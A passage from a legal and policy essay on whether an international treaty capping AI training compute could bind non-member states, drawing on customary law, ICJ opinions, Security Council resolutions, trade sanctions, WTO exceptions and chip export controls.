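- Practice must be extensive and virtually uniform. A short time is not fatal if that condition holds.
- States must act from a sense of legal duty.

Denmark and the Netherlands had cited some fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance. More than half involved states that were, or soon became, parties to the convention, so they were weak evidence of what states thought the law required of non-parties. The American lawyer Richard Baxter later pointed out that the more states join a treaty, the less evidence remains of how states behave without it.

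A limit of 10^24 FLOP would fail most of these tests. The EU's threshold is 10^25, and a 2025 California law applies to models above 10^26. Neither forbids training, and the figures differ so much that no uniform practice exists. The MIRI draft also lets the head of its technical body change key thresholds in an emergency, for up to thirty days at a time, so they could change faster than custom can form.

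A broader rule, such as a duty to prevent the training of systems that nobody can control, would have a better chance. It would affect the United States and China most. If both stopped training such systems and declared that the law required them to stop, and other states did the same, a customary rule could form within a few years. Something similar happened in space. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, governments let satellites pass over their territory without protest, and by 1963 hardly any government disputed the freedom to orbit.

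Arms control gives less reason to think that rules will bind states that have not joined. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice found that no rule limits a state's level of armaments unless the state has accepted one. In 1996 it found, by 11 votes to 3, that neither customary law nor treaties comprehensively ban the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Nearly every state had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty by then, but the nuclear powers still relied on their weapons for deterrence. A government with a large AI cluster would cite both findings to argue that it is not bound by a regime it has not joined.

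### Objectors, and rules that allow no objection

Even if a customary rule formed, Saudi Arabia might escape it as a **persistent objector**. According to the International Law Commission, a state must object while the rule is forming, do so clearly and openly, and keep objecting. Norway did this with a rule limiting how wide a bay a country could close off as its own waters. When Britain invoked that rule against Norway, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1951 that it could not apply to a country that had always opposed it.

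The American position on the seabed shows how complicated such claims become. The United States passed its own seabed-mining law in 1980 and has rejected the authority's monopoly ever since. But in 1970 it had voted for a UN declaration that the seabed's resources are the common heritage of mankind, so critics can argue that it accepted the principle before it objected.

An objection to international control of AI in general may not count either. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. His statement is evidence against any American *opinio juris*, but it is weaker as a legal objection because it was aimed at institutions and no specific rule was yet forming. A government that wants to stay free of a rule would be wise to name that rule when it objects,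 and members of a regime should expect such objections as soon as they begin to call their limit customary.

A **peremptory norm**, a rule that the community of states accepts as allowing no exceptions, binds even states that object to it. The International Law Commission's 2022 list of these norms includes the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture, and contains nothing about technology. The ban on genocide would not cover a laboratory that recklessly risked human extinction, even if doing so were at least as bad as genocide, because genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group.

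### The duty to prevent harm abroad

States also owe one another duties of care even without a treaty. The oldest leading case concerns a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and forests across the American border. In 1941 the arbitrators declared that no state may let people use its territory to cause such injury in another country, if the damage is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing.

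The rule also covers harms other than pollution. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states.

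The *Pulp Mills* judgment of 2010 developed the duty further. Argentina objected to pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform the river's joint commission in time, but Argentina had not proved harmful pollution, and the mill already running stayed open. Some of the Court's reasoning also applied to states outside the river treaty. A state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant damage to another state's environment, and general international law requires an environmental assessment before an industrial project that might cause serious harm across a border.

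The most important recent authority is *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, an advisory opinion the International Court of Justice gave unanimously in July 2025. Advisory opinions are not binding, but governments and courts treat them as strong statements of the law. The judges rejected the argument that the duty to prevent harm covers only direct damage from one country to its neighbour. They described it as a duty of **due diligence**, which means a state must make a proper effort but does not have to succeed. The effort required depends on the probability and severity of the harm together.

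The Court also dealt with states outside the climate treaties. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks, called this a key point because the United States was withdrawing from the Paris Agreement. The judges found that customary duties are the same for every state. A non-member that cooperates with the treaties' members in an equivalent way may be meeting those duties. A non-member that does not cooperate in this way "has the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies meet those duties.

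A state outside a treaty may still choose another way to comply, but the judges' approach gives it a reason to follow the treaty. They treated what parties do under the climate treaties as partly an expression of customary law, whereas the judges in 1969 discounted what parties did under the continental shelf convention.

The members of an AI treaty could not apply the passage to AI as it stands. Nearly every state belongs to the UN climate convention, whereas the treaty in the example has 62 members. The judges also relied on a risk that they considered "indisputably established" by a large body of agreed science. The UN's new scientific panel on AI might one day provide a comparable body of science, though the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members.

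Most of these authorities concern the environment, which is another difficulty. The Corfu case is an exception, and the International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on hazardous activities also cover harm to people and property. The articles apply to activities whose physical consequences might harm another country, and they expressly include activities with a low probability of causing disaster. That description fits a system that might kill people abroad well, but it is a poor fit for an agent that reads files on a foreign server, as in the Medicare breach. Governments already disagree about how far the duty applies to computer networks. Britain said in 2021 that state practice did not yet support a specific customary rule for cyberspace, while France, Germany and Japan hold that states must not knowingly let others use their territory for cyberattacks.

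### Arrangements that claim to hold for everyone

Some institutions have legal effects for states that never joined them. In September 1948, members of a Zionist armed group in Jerusalem murdered Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The UN wanted compensation from Israel, which was not yet a member. In its 1949 opinion on reparation for injuries, the International Court of Justice advised that fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, could create an organisation whose legal existence non-members also had to accept. The UN could therefore bring a claim, and Israel paid $54,628 in 1950.

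An AI inspectorate with enough members might gain the same standing. If Saudi police beat up one of its officials at Riyadh airport, it could demand compensation in its own name, but it could not demand entry to a data centre. Although Israel had to recognise that the UN existed, its duty to protect an envoy came from general international law, not UN membership. The number of founders also matters, not just their power, and two superpowers are a much smaller share of the world's states than fifty states were in 1945.

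The Antarctic Treaty, signed by twelve governments in 1959, is the usual example of a few states making rules for all. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions across the continent and requires each party to make "appropriate efforts" to ensure that nobody acts against it. The MIRI clause about helping to restrain non-members works in much the same way, since both texts place the duty on members and outsiders face only pressure.

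Lawyers sometimes call a treaty regime that binds even states outside it an **objective regime**. Humphrey Waldock, the International Law Commission's rapporteur for the Vienna Convention, proposed an article on such regimes in 1964, but the Commission dropped it and left the matter to consent and custom. Malaysia began attacking the Antarctic Treaty system at the UN in 1983 as a club of rich states, then joined the treaty in 2011. The treaty now has nearly 60 parties, and no outsider has seriously tested it.

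The Antarctic regime's success owes much to Antarctica itself, which has no native population and no universally recognised government, and where few outsiders could afford to operate. A data centre in Riyadh, by contrast, is on undisputed Saudi territory. Members of an AI regime can claim to act in the world's interest, as the Antarctic powers do, but Saudi Arabia would have a much stronger reply than Malaysia had.

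### Orders from the Security Council

The UN Security Council can impose a duty on a state that refuses it. All UN members have agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 those duties override their duties under other treaties. In a sense, the state still consented in advance by joining the UN.

The Council has used this power against a state outside a weapons treaty. After North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb, the Council decided in October 2006 that the country must abandon its nuclear weapons. This made the duty binding whether or not the withdrawal had been valid, but North Korea ignored it.

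Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, went further because it applied to every state and had no end date. Investigators had just exposed the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who had sold nuclear technology abroad. The resolution requires states to give no support to private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to pass and enforce laws against such groups, and to control related materials at home and at their borders.

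Several governments objected that the Council was legislating. The Charter gives it power to deal with threats to peace, which critics take to mean particular crises. They argue that general rules need treaties that each state can accept or refuse, and that fifteen governments should not write them for the rest. India said that it would not accept any reading of the resolution that imposed duties from treaties it had not joined. Pakistan, which had a seat on the Council, denied that the Council could act as a world legislature but voted for the text after it was changed. Supporters replied that the treaties covered states but not private buyers, and that this gap was too dangerous to leave open during years of negotiation. The objection has lost much of its legal force, because the Charter's wording does not clearly exclude general measures and most states have since reported to the resolution's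 committee. It still suggests that political resistance could limit how often the Council imposes such rules.

Resolution 1540 already has some bearing on AI. It requires states to have laws against helping a private group make a biological weapon, and those laws should cover a company that knowingly supplied a model for that purpose. The resolution does not address how much compute was used to train the model. No Council decision so far limits AI training, so the run in Riyadh would not breach any.

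A new resolution would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Any of these five could veto it to protect itself or a friendly state, because the Charter does not make a party to a dispute abstain from votes on binding measures of this kind. The route is therefore useless against a superpower that stays outside the regime. It is much more promising if the United States and China have both joined, since they would need only to keep the other three from vetoing and find enough further votes. The resolution could then bind Saudi Arabia without its consent. The Council might find it easier to follow the 2004 model and order states to control their companies than to cap governments' own activities.

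### Cooperate or stay out

High-seas fishing has produced a softer method. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 covers fish that migrate or live across the edge of national waters. Regional organisations manage these stocks by setting quotas and other rules. Article 8 gives access to the fish only to states that join the relevant organisation or agree to apply its rules. Under Article 17, a state that does neither must still cooperate and must not license its ships to fish for the regulated stocks.

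This duty binds outsiders only if they are parties to the Agreement itself. Those states consented to a general promise, which binds them to detailed rules that others write. If a state has joined neither, the members can only take lawful steps to deter its ships and encourage it to cooperate. That state still has a general duty under the law of the sea to help conserve fish, but no specific quota.

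An AI regime could copy these two layers. A short framework treaty, open to every state, would commit its members to follow a technical body's limits or else do no training above them. Saudi Arabia might sign that more readily than the full MIRI draft, since it would not have to open its data centres to inspectors unless it wanted to train large models. It would then have a duty under the treaty when the company in Riyadh began its training run. But a framework this demanding might attract few of the states it is meant for. Fishing states also accepted that nobody owns the fish in the open sea, whereas a government will regard the chips it has paid for as its own.

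### The run in Riyadh

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), three law professors in Hong Kong, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, make the fullest argument that states already have a duty to regulate AI. They start from the **precautionary principle**. Its best-known wording, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They argue that the principle now extends beyond environmental law, because treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety use it too. In their view, it is meant for dangers whose very existence scientists dispute, and AI is one of them. They conclude that the principle, combined with the right to life, obliges states to regulate AI before anyone proves that it could cause extinction.

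The climate opinion, issued four months later, supports part of this. The judges agreed that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". But they used precaution to help determine how much care the duty to prevent harm requires, and did not announce a separate rule of precaution for every technology.

Druzin and colleagues cite much of the contrary authority themselves. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment. On a weaker reading, the principle permits governments to regulate but does not require them to. The three authors would like developers to prove that a model is safe before they sell it, but they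 concede that this reversal of the burden of proof does not have enough international support. The Court declined to read such a reversal into the river treaty in *Pulp Mills*.

The right to life adds less here than it seems to, because Saudi Arabia has not joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty protecting that right, and China has signed but not ratified it. Customary international law also protects life, but governments disagree about what they owe to people outside their borders.

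State practice is the hardest test for the argument. As of 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, beginning with GPT-4, according to an estimate that MIRI cites. No government has publicly claimed that any of those runs broke international law. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, writes that states outside the EU have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. He observes that many people in developing countries worry less about misuse than about being left behind. Governments with those worries are unlikely to say that the law already obliges them to hold back.

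Those 30 models weaken the charge against Saudi Arabia in another way. If larger runs elsewhere did no catastrophic harm, it is hard to show that this one carries a serious risk by itself. The members could reply that acts harmless alone may be dangerous together, as the judges accepted for emissions. But scientists can measure how emissions add up, and nobody can yet say how much one more model adds to the danger of superintelligence.

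The protest would therefore fail if it rested on the limit of 10^24 FLOP, but it would have a better chance if it rested on how the Saudi government had supervised the company. Saudi Arabia endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm in 2023, so it could hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk. The members could use the elements of due diligence in the climate opinion to decide what to ask.

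| Element of care | What the Court expects for the climate | What it might mean in Riyadh |
|---|---|---|
| Law and enforcement | Rules for public and private operators, with monitoring | A legal power to inspect the run and stop it |
| Information | Active efforts to learn how likely and how serious the harm is | Access to the company's test results |
| Current standards | Attention to binding and non-binding ones | A reason for exceeding the treaty's limit |
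| Capability | More from states with greater means | A high standard, since the state can afford skilled regulators |
| Assessment | A study before particularly significant projects | A written risk assessment before training starts |
| Notification | Warning and consultation where prevention needs them | Advance notice to other governments |

If the government had done none of this, a lawyer could credibly argue that it was in breach, though no court has yet applied the duty to AI training. If it had done all of it and let the run go ahead, the members would have little left to argue. The third row shows how a treaty can affect a non-member without binding it. The treaty's limit would be evidence of what careful states do, and stronger evidence as more states joined.

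The duty is also hard to meet for governments that know less than the companies they regulate. Chesterman notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford University's index. He considers the divide between public and private power more important than those between East and West or North and South. What due diligence requires depends on a state's capacity, so a poor country with a foreign-owned data centre might not be at fault for missing a danger that only the owner could see.

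Even a clear breach would be hard to take to court. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, explains that states owe the climate duty to the international community as a whole. A state that has suffered no injury can therefore demand that a breach stop, though according to Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* it cannot claim reparations for itself. If the same held for AI, any government could complain about the run. But the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that accept its jurisdiction, and Saudi Arabia, the United States and China have not accepted it for disputes in general.

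The UN General Assembly could instead ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change in March 2023. This does not require the consent of the states concerned, and the climate opinion took 28 months. Asking early carries some risk, because the Court said in 2025 that it cannot anticipate law that states have not yet made. If it found no duty specific to AI, non-members would cite that finding. It would be better to ask after a treaty has attracted many members and the scientific panel has reported on the danger. The treaty's drafters can prepare by putting the duty of care in a separate article from the compute limit, so that a court could treat the duty as general law even if the limit only ever binds members.

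## Trade limits and benefits aimed at non-members

Saudi Arabia may have no legal duty to stop the training run in Riyadh, but the treaty's members still decide what they sell to it and buy from it. They can refuse to supply chips, or close their markets to Saudi AI services. They can also reserve something the Saudi government wants, such as time on a large computing cluster, for states that join. Saudi Arabia would still be legally free to stay out, but it would give up more by doing so.

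### The sum a non-member faces

A government can work out roughly what staying out is worth to it by subtraction:

value of staying out = gain from ignoring the rules − lost trade − lost access

A non-member's gain from staying out includes profits from unrestricted AI and the inspection costs it avoids. Lost trade covers the sales it can no longer make to members, and lost access covers what it can no longer get from them, above all chips.

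Suppose Saudi Arabia gains 12 units a year by staying out. If every other country joined, it would lose trade worth 16 units and access worth 8. Suppose also that both losses are proportional to the members' share of the world market.

| Members' share of the market | Gain | Lost trade | Lost access | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 50% | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 75% | 12 | 12 | 6 | −6 |

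With these invented numbers, Saudi Arabia has a reason to join only once the members hold more than half of the market. But if the members include the only makers of advanced chips, Saudi Arabia loses all 8 units of access at once, and a group with 25% of the market is enough to cancel its gain (12 − 4 − 8 = 0).

Each country that joins also raises the pressure on the rest. Suppose a second outsider has 12% of the market and faces the same possible losses as Saudi Arabia, but gains only 9 by staying out. If the group starts with 40% of the market, the second country would lose 9.6 by staying out, so it joins. That raises the group's share to 52%, at which point Saudi Arabia would lose about 12.5, so it joins too. If the group starts with 35%, the second country would lose only 8.4, and neither country joins.

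Members also lose from these penalties, because their own companies lose the blocked sales. A group with a tenth of the world market that refused to trade with everyone else would mostly isolate itself. In this example, a government can lose at most 24 units, so no penalty could change the decision of one that valued being first to superintelligence at 100 units.

### Ozone, chemical weapons and reactor fuel

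The best-known trade clause against outsiders is Article 4 of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and, after an amendment, stop exporting to them in 1993. In 1993 members also stopped importing refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products containing the chemicals from non-members. They considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them, but decided this was impractical.

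Under paragraph 8 of the same article, members could trade with a non-member as if it had joined, provided that the non-member sent in its data and a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the limits.

Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and the economist Scott Barrett gives its ban on trade with non-members much of the credit. South Korea is the clearest case. It was expanding its own production of the restricted chemicals in the late 1980s, but it also exported refrigerators and cars, and it joined in 1992, before the ban extended to products containing the chemicals. Taiwan could not join but followed the limits anyway, partly to avoid the ban. China and India, which had large markets at home, joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to a fund that would pay developing countries' costs. Chemical companies had also found substitutes by then,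 so compliance was fairly cheap for everyone, whereas frontier AI has no substitute.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Members may not trade chemicals on the first schedule, the most dangerous ones, such as nerve agents, with non-members. Since April 2000 they also may not trade those on the second schedule, which have some industrial uses and include an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas. Members may export chemicals on the third schedule, which industry uses in bulk, to non-members if the buyer's government certifies how the buyer will use them.

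The United States is the country these limits most plausibly influenced. Its Senate approved the convention in April 1997, five days before it took effect, after the American chemical industry warned that staying out could cost it up to $600 million a year in sales. The president and senior military officers also supported the convention, so the industry's warning was one reason among several. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out for security reasons despite more than 25 years of trade limits, and the loss of some chemical imports is small compared with those concerns.

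The nuclear case is the most discouraging. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under the group's guidelines from 1992 on, members were to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear sites, with an exception for the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. This hurt India, whose reactors were running at around half capacity by 2008 because they lacked uranium, but India still did not join the treaty. In September 2008 the group exempted India from the inspection requirement under heavy pressure from the United States, which wanted India as a partner.

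In return, India accepted inspections at its civilian reactors and repeated its promise not to test. It kept its weapons, and eight reactors stayed closed to inspectors. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, and China went on to build more reactors there. Denying India nuclear trade therefore won some concessions, but only after 34 years. Another large non-member could conclude that it need only wait until a powerful member wants better relations with it. A similar bargain would be nearly useless for a halt on superintelligence, because a government could train whatever it liked in the computing clusters that stayed closed to inspectors.

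### Nordhaus's climate club

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, built the best-known model of a trade penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He divided the world into 15 regions, each of which decides whether to join a club. Members must charge at least a set price for carbon emissions, and they put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. He tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%, and looked for stable coalitions, in which no region or group of regions would do better by changing its choice.

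No climate club that cut emissions much was stable without a tariff on non-members. The tariff needed to bring in nearly every region depended on the carbon price that members had to adopt. A few per cent was enough at the lower prices, and about 5% was needed at $50 a tonne. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside.

This result comes from a model, and it depends on two assumptions that fit AI poorly. The first is that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus knew how much this mattered, and he proposed changing trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid countermeasures. The second is that members earn money from the tariff, which gives them a reason to keep charging it. Most AI proposals rely instead on export bans, which cost members sales, so each member would be tempted to let its own companies sell.

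For a country that could compete in frontier AI, giving it up is also a bigger sacrifice than adopting a low carbon price, so by Nordhaus's logic the penalty for staying out would have to be heavier. A light penalty might be enough for a country that could not compete anyway.

### Denying chips and supervising them

Scher and colleagues rely mainly on denying goods to non-members. Article VI of their draft sorts chips and equipment into three groups, with different rules for members and non-members.

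| Item | Sale to a member | Sale to a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approved unless there is a reason to refuse | Refused unless there is a reason to approve |
| Machines for making AI chips | Needs the consent of the whole Executive Council | Refused unless there is a reason to approve |
| Other advanced chips and the machines for making them | Free | Only with authorisation and tracking |

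The last row is much broader than the others. The draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better as advanced. Factories have used that technology since about 2011, and the definition covers the processors in phones, laptops and many cars. A non-member would therefore need the coalition's permission for much of its ordinary electronics. That makes the threat severe, but many companies in member states would also lose business if the coalition carried it out.

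In return, the draft lets members own and run large chip clusters as long as inspectors can check what they do with them, much as countries without nuclear weapons may have reactors if they accept inspections. In its post on outsiders, MIRI adds that members could use the coalition's own clusters for socially useful work, and that richer members should give poorer ones technical assistance and help with costs. Members also would not buy AI services from outsiders, whose firms could otherwise undercut theirs.

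Under Article VI on its own, a company in a non-member country could still rent chips in a member country if inspectors monitored them, which weakens the incentive to join. Scher and colleagues note that members could close this route too. Leaving it open may be wiser, since a country that can rent monitored chips has less need for its own, and where the chips are matters more to the regime's purpose than which countries have signed.

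If a non-member moves towards superintelligence anyway, the draft provides for sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans before anything more forceful. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments have dealt with such states. North Korea is an awkward example, because it kept its nuclear weapons despite some of the harshest sanctions in the world.

### Penalties that rise automatically

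The middle-powers proposal uses similar limits on chips and AI services, but its members would have to put pressure on the United States and China. The agreement would therefore set penalties in advance by listing red lines for AI research and attaching a measure to each. As a non-member crossed more red lines, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation.

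All members would act at the same time, so that the outsider could not single out one country to blame and punish. The drafters also hope for a chain reaction like the one in the numerical example. If one superpower joined, the other would face most of the world economy and have strong reasons to follow.

Automatic penalties reduce the temptation to excuse a friendly country, as governments did with India. But a government that promises in 2027 to cut off all trade with the United States at a later date may not follow through. The threat depends more on whether outsiders believe the promise than on the schedule. A schedule that nobody believes could be worse than none, because an outsider might cross a red line expecting no penalty.

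### Good standing without membership

Forethought adds a status between membership and exclusion, called good standing. A country qualifies if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without the joint project's permission, and has not attacked members with cyber weapons or by other means. It does not have to join, invest or accept anyone's authority over its other AI work. This status is similar to the one in paragraph 8 of the ozone treaty's trade article.

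Countries in good standing could buy access to the project's models and trade in products that AI had developed. Members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries in good standing would also share a tenth of the project's equity, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. Countries not in good standing would get none of these benefits, and members would exclude them from all AI-related trade.

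The payments would make the most difference to countries that are least important to the limit. If the project paid out $1 trillion in a year and every country other than the nine founders was in good standing, Lesotho would receive about $290 million, roughly an eighth of its GDP. India would receive about $10 billion, or 0.25% of its GDP. The right to buy AI services would probably matter more to India than the money.

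Forethought's plan also reserves frontier chips, the H100 and better, for full members. As a non-member, Saudi Arabia could therefore obey the training limit and still lose its supply. This gives it a reason to invest in the project but weakens the offer to countries that want to comply without joining. The plan also does not specify who would verify their compliance. The ozone treaty at least required non-members to submit their data first, and an AI agreement could require a register of large clusters and occasional inspections.

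### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would judge governments rather than companies. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan, describe how a few major states could start it:

1. The founders agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI.
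2. The organisation checks whether each country's rules, and its enforcement of them, meet the standards.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified ones.
4. They may also ban exports of specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

The third and fourth steps can be conditions of certification. A country would then have to write the trade bans into its own law before it could be certified, so each new member would increase the penalty for the remaining outsiders by adding its market to the bans.

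Civil aviation, one of the models for the plan, suggests that judging governments can work. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator found that Mexico's oversight of its airlines fell short of international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, however safe each airline was. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. The penalty was narrow, it was clear what Mexico had to fix, and its airlines had good reason to lobby for the changes.

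The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose is far wider. It covers goods whose supply chains "embody AI", which in 2026 could include a shirt from a factory that uses a chatbot to schedule shifts. Customs officers could not identify such goods, and the ozone treaty's members dropped their last step because of the same difficulty. A ban on AI services and on products that contain an AI model would be easier to enforce.

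The plan also excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, because its designers expect such AI to need separate rules. It might therefore work well against unsafe products, but it leaves the same gap as the defence exemption in the EU's AI Act.

### What trade law allows

Most countries that would impose these measures, and most they would target, belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, a member must give every other member the terms it gives its most favoured trading partner, and it generally may not ban imports or exports. A separate treaty covers services, and each country lists the sectors it opens under it. If a country has opened computer services, a ban on foreign AI services would probably breach that commitment. In 2005 the WTO's appeals body found that an American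 ban on foreign online gambling breached a commitment of this kind.

A coalition would therefore need an exception. Article XX of the GATT allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same position. In the most useful case, the United States had banned shrimp imports from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the appeals body accepted the ban's purpose but faulted its method, because the United States required every country to adopt essentially the American programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then agreed to certify any programme that was comparably effective, and in 2001 the appeals body upheld the revised ban.

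Certifying whole countries for AI safety could pass the same test if the system accepted different laws that achieved the same result, and if its founders had offered to negotiate seriously with every affected country. A ban on trade with a country merely because it had not signed would be harder to defend. Forethought's "good standing" criterion is easier to defend than MIRI's distinction between members and non-members because good standing depends on what a country does.

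Article XXI of the GATT lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security, but mainly in connection with nuclear materials, military supplies, or a war or other emergency in international relations. Governments disagree about who decides whether these conditions are met, and the United States says that each state judges for itself. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could review whether an emergency existed, and in 2022 another panel rejected the American claim that an emergency justified its steel tariffs. A gradual build-up of chips in a peaceful country might not count as an emergency. A UN Security Council order would remove the doubt, because Article XXI also protects measures taken under the UN Charter to keep the peace.

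The coalition could also ask the WTO in advance for a waiver from its trade rules. The Kimberley Process, which aims to stop rebel armies from financing themselves with diamonds, requires its participants to ban trade in rough diamonds with non-participants. Several participants requested a waiver for this ban, and WTO members granted it in May 2003. The WTO decides by consensus where it can, but three-quarters of its members can grant a waiver by vote, so a single country outside the coalition could not necessarily block one.

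In practice, losing a case carries little risk. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocks new appointments, so a government that loses can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing. Wilse-Samson observes in *Trade Controls* that this decay gives more freedom to states that want to use trade coercively. Their targets also gain that freedom. A waiver would still be worth having, since it would make a small member's penalties look lawful and a superpower's retaliation look less lawful.

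### Retaliation against one member at a time

A superpower outside the coalition could respond with its own export controls instead of going to court. China set up its controls from the late 1990s mainly to follow international rules against the spread of weapons, but its 2020 Export Control Law gave it a tool for wider economic pressure, according to an account relayed by China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network. In January 2026 China used the law against Japan after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. It banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they were for military purposes, and signalled tighter licensing of rare earths. According to Just Security's *Asia’s Administrative Arms Race*, Japanese companies soon reported disruption.

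The Netherlands, on which any chip ban depends, has had a similar experience. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company based in Nijmegen. China stopped exports from Nexperia's factory in China, and carmakers in several countries warned that they would run out of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

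The United States has broken up a majority in the same way. In April 2025, 63 states at the International Maritime Organization (which Trager and colleagues also use as a model) voted for a charge on ships' carbon emissions. Before the final vote in October, Washington threatened supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and other penalties. Members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

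The middle-powers proposal would have members share the cost of retaliation. If a superpower's measures cost one member 30 units and twenty members shared the loss equally, each would bear 1.5. Money can make up for lost exports fairly well, but it is a poor replacement for rare earths that nobody else refines, or for the American protection on which Japan and many European countries rely. A superpower could also offer a member benefits for leaving. When a critic raised this, one of the drafters accepted that the first version had not dealt with it and suggested very heavy penalties for members who defect. He also thought that only governments that truly feared superintelligence would hold firm. He is probably right about which governments would hold firm, but heavy penalties for leaving would make cautious governments slower to join.

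If the United States and China both led the coalition, most of this danger would disappear. The remaining outsiders could hurt individual members, for instance by cutting oil sales, but few could do so without hurting themselves more.

### Smuggled chips

The Western allies jointly embargoed exports of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc through a body called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from it for today's chip controls. The list of banned goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and tempted members to break the rules. The Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. In the best-known case, a Toshiba subsidiary sold it machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers in the early 1980s. The allies also quarrelled over whose companies lost business, although they shared an enemy and depended on American protection. The MIRI draft would control even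 ordinary phone and laptop chips, so its list would be long from the start, whereas CoCom's grew gradually, and a shorter list would be easier to enforce.

Today's controls leak too. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Leaks on that scale are tolerable if the aim is to slow a rival's industry, but not if one training run could be fatal. If the smuggled chips matched the H100, 1,400 of them, or 1% of the middle estimate, could run at half speed and reach the MIRI draft's limit in about 17 days.

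MIRI's plan to track chips from the factory should catch much more smuggling than export licences do, because China, as a member, would help look for missing chips. The plan does little about chips that buyers already have. CSIS (2025), another Washington think tank, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained one model on chips it had stockpiled before the controls of October 2022, and its R1 model on chips that were not restricted until a year later. Any outsider that saw a treaty coming would stockpile in the same way. MIRI replies that stockpiles shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete, but that would take several years, and the regime is meant to prevent even a single dangerous training run.

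Ideas are even harder to restrict. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains that export controls can in principle cover algorithms and trained models, but generally exempt basic research and anything already public. Non-members can download an open-weight model and read most of the papers behind it, whatever export controls the coalition imposes.

Export controls have also become less stable. Governments once coordinated them through four informal supplier groups, which decide by consensus and whose lists many non-members follow voluntarily. The United States helped found all four and, according to SIPRI, was "until recently" a leading member. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* finds that states increasingly impose controls alone and even bargain over them in trade deals. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved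 Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. An outsider that expects such a deal will take the penalty less seriously, so a treaty should let members lift its chip ban only when the outsider accepts the limit on training.

### Outsiders that build their own chips

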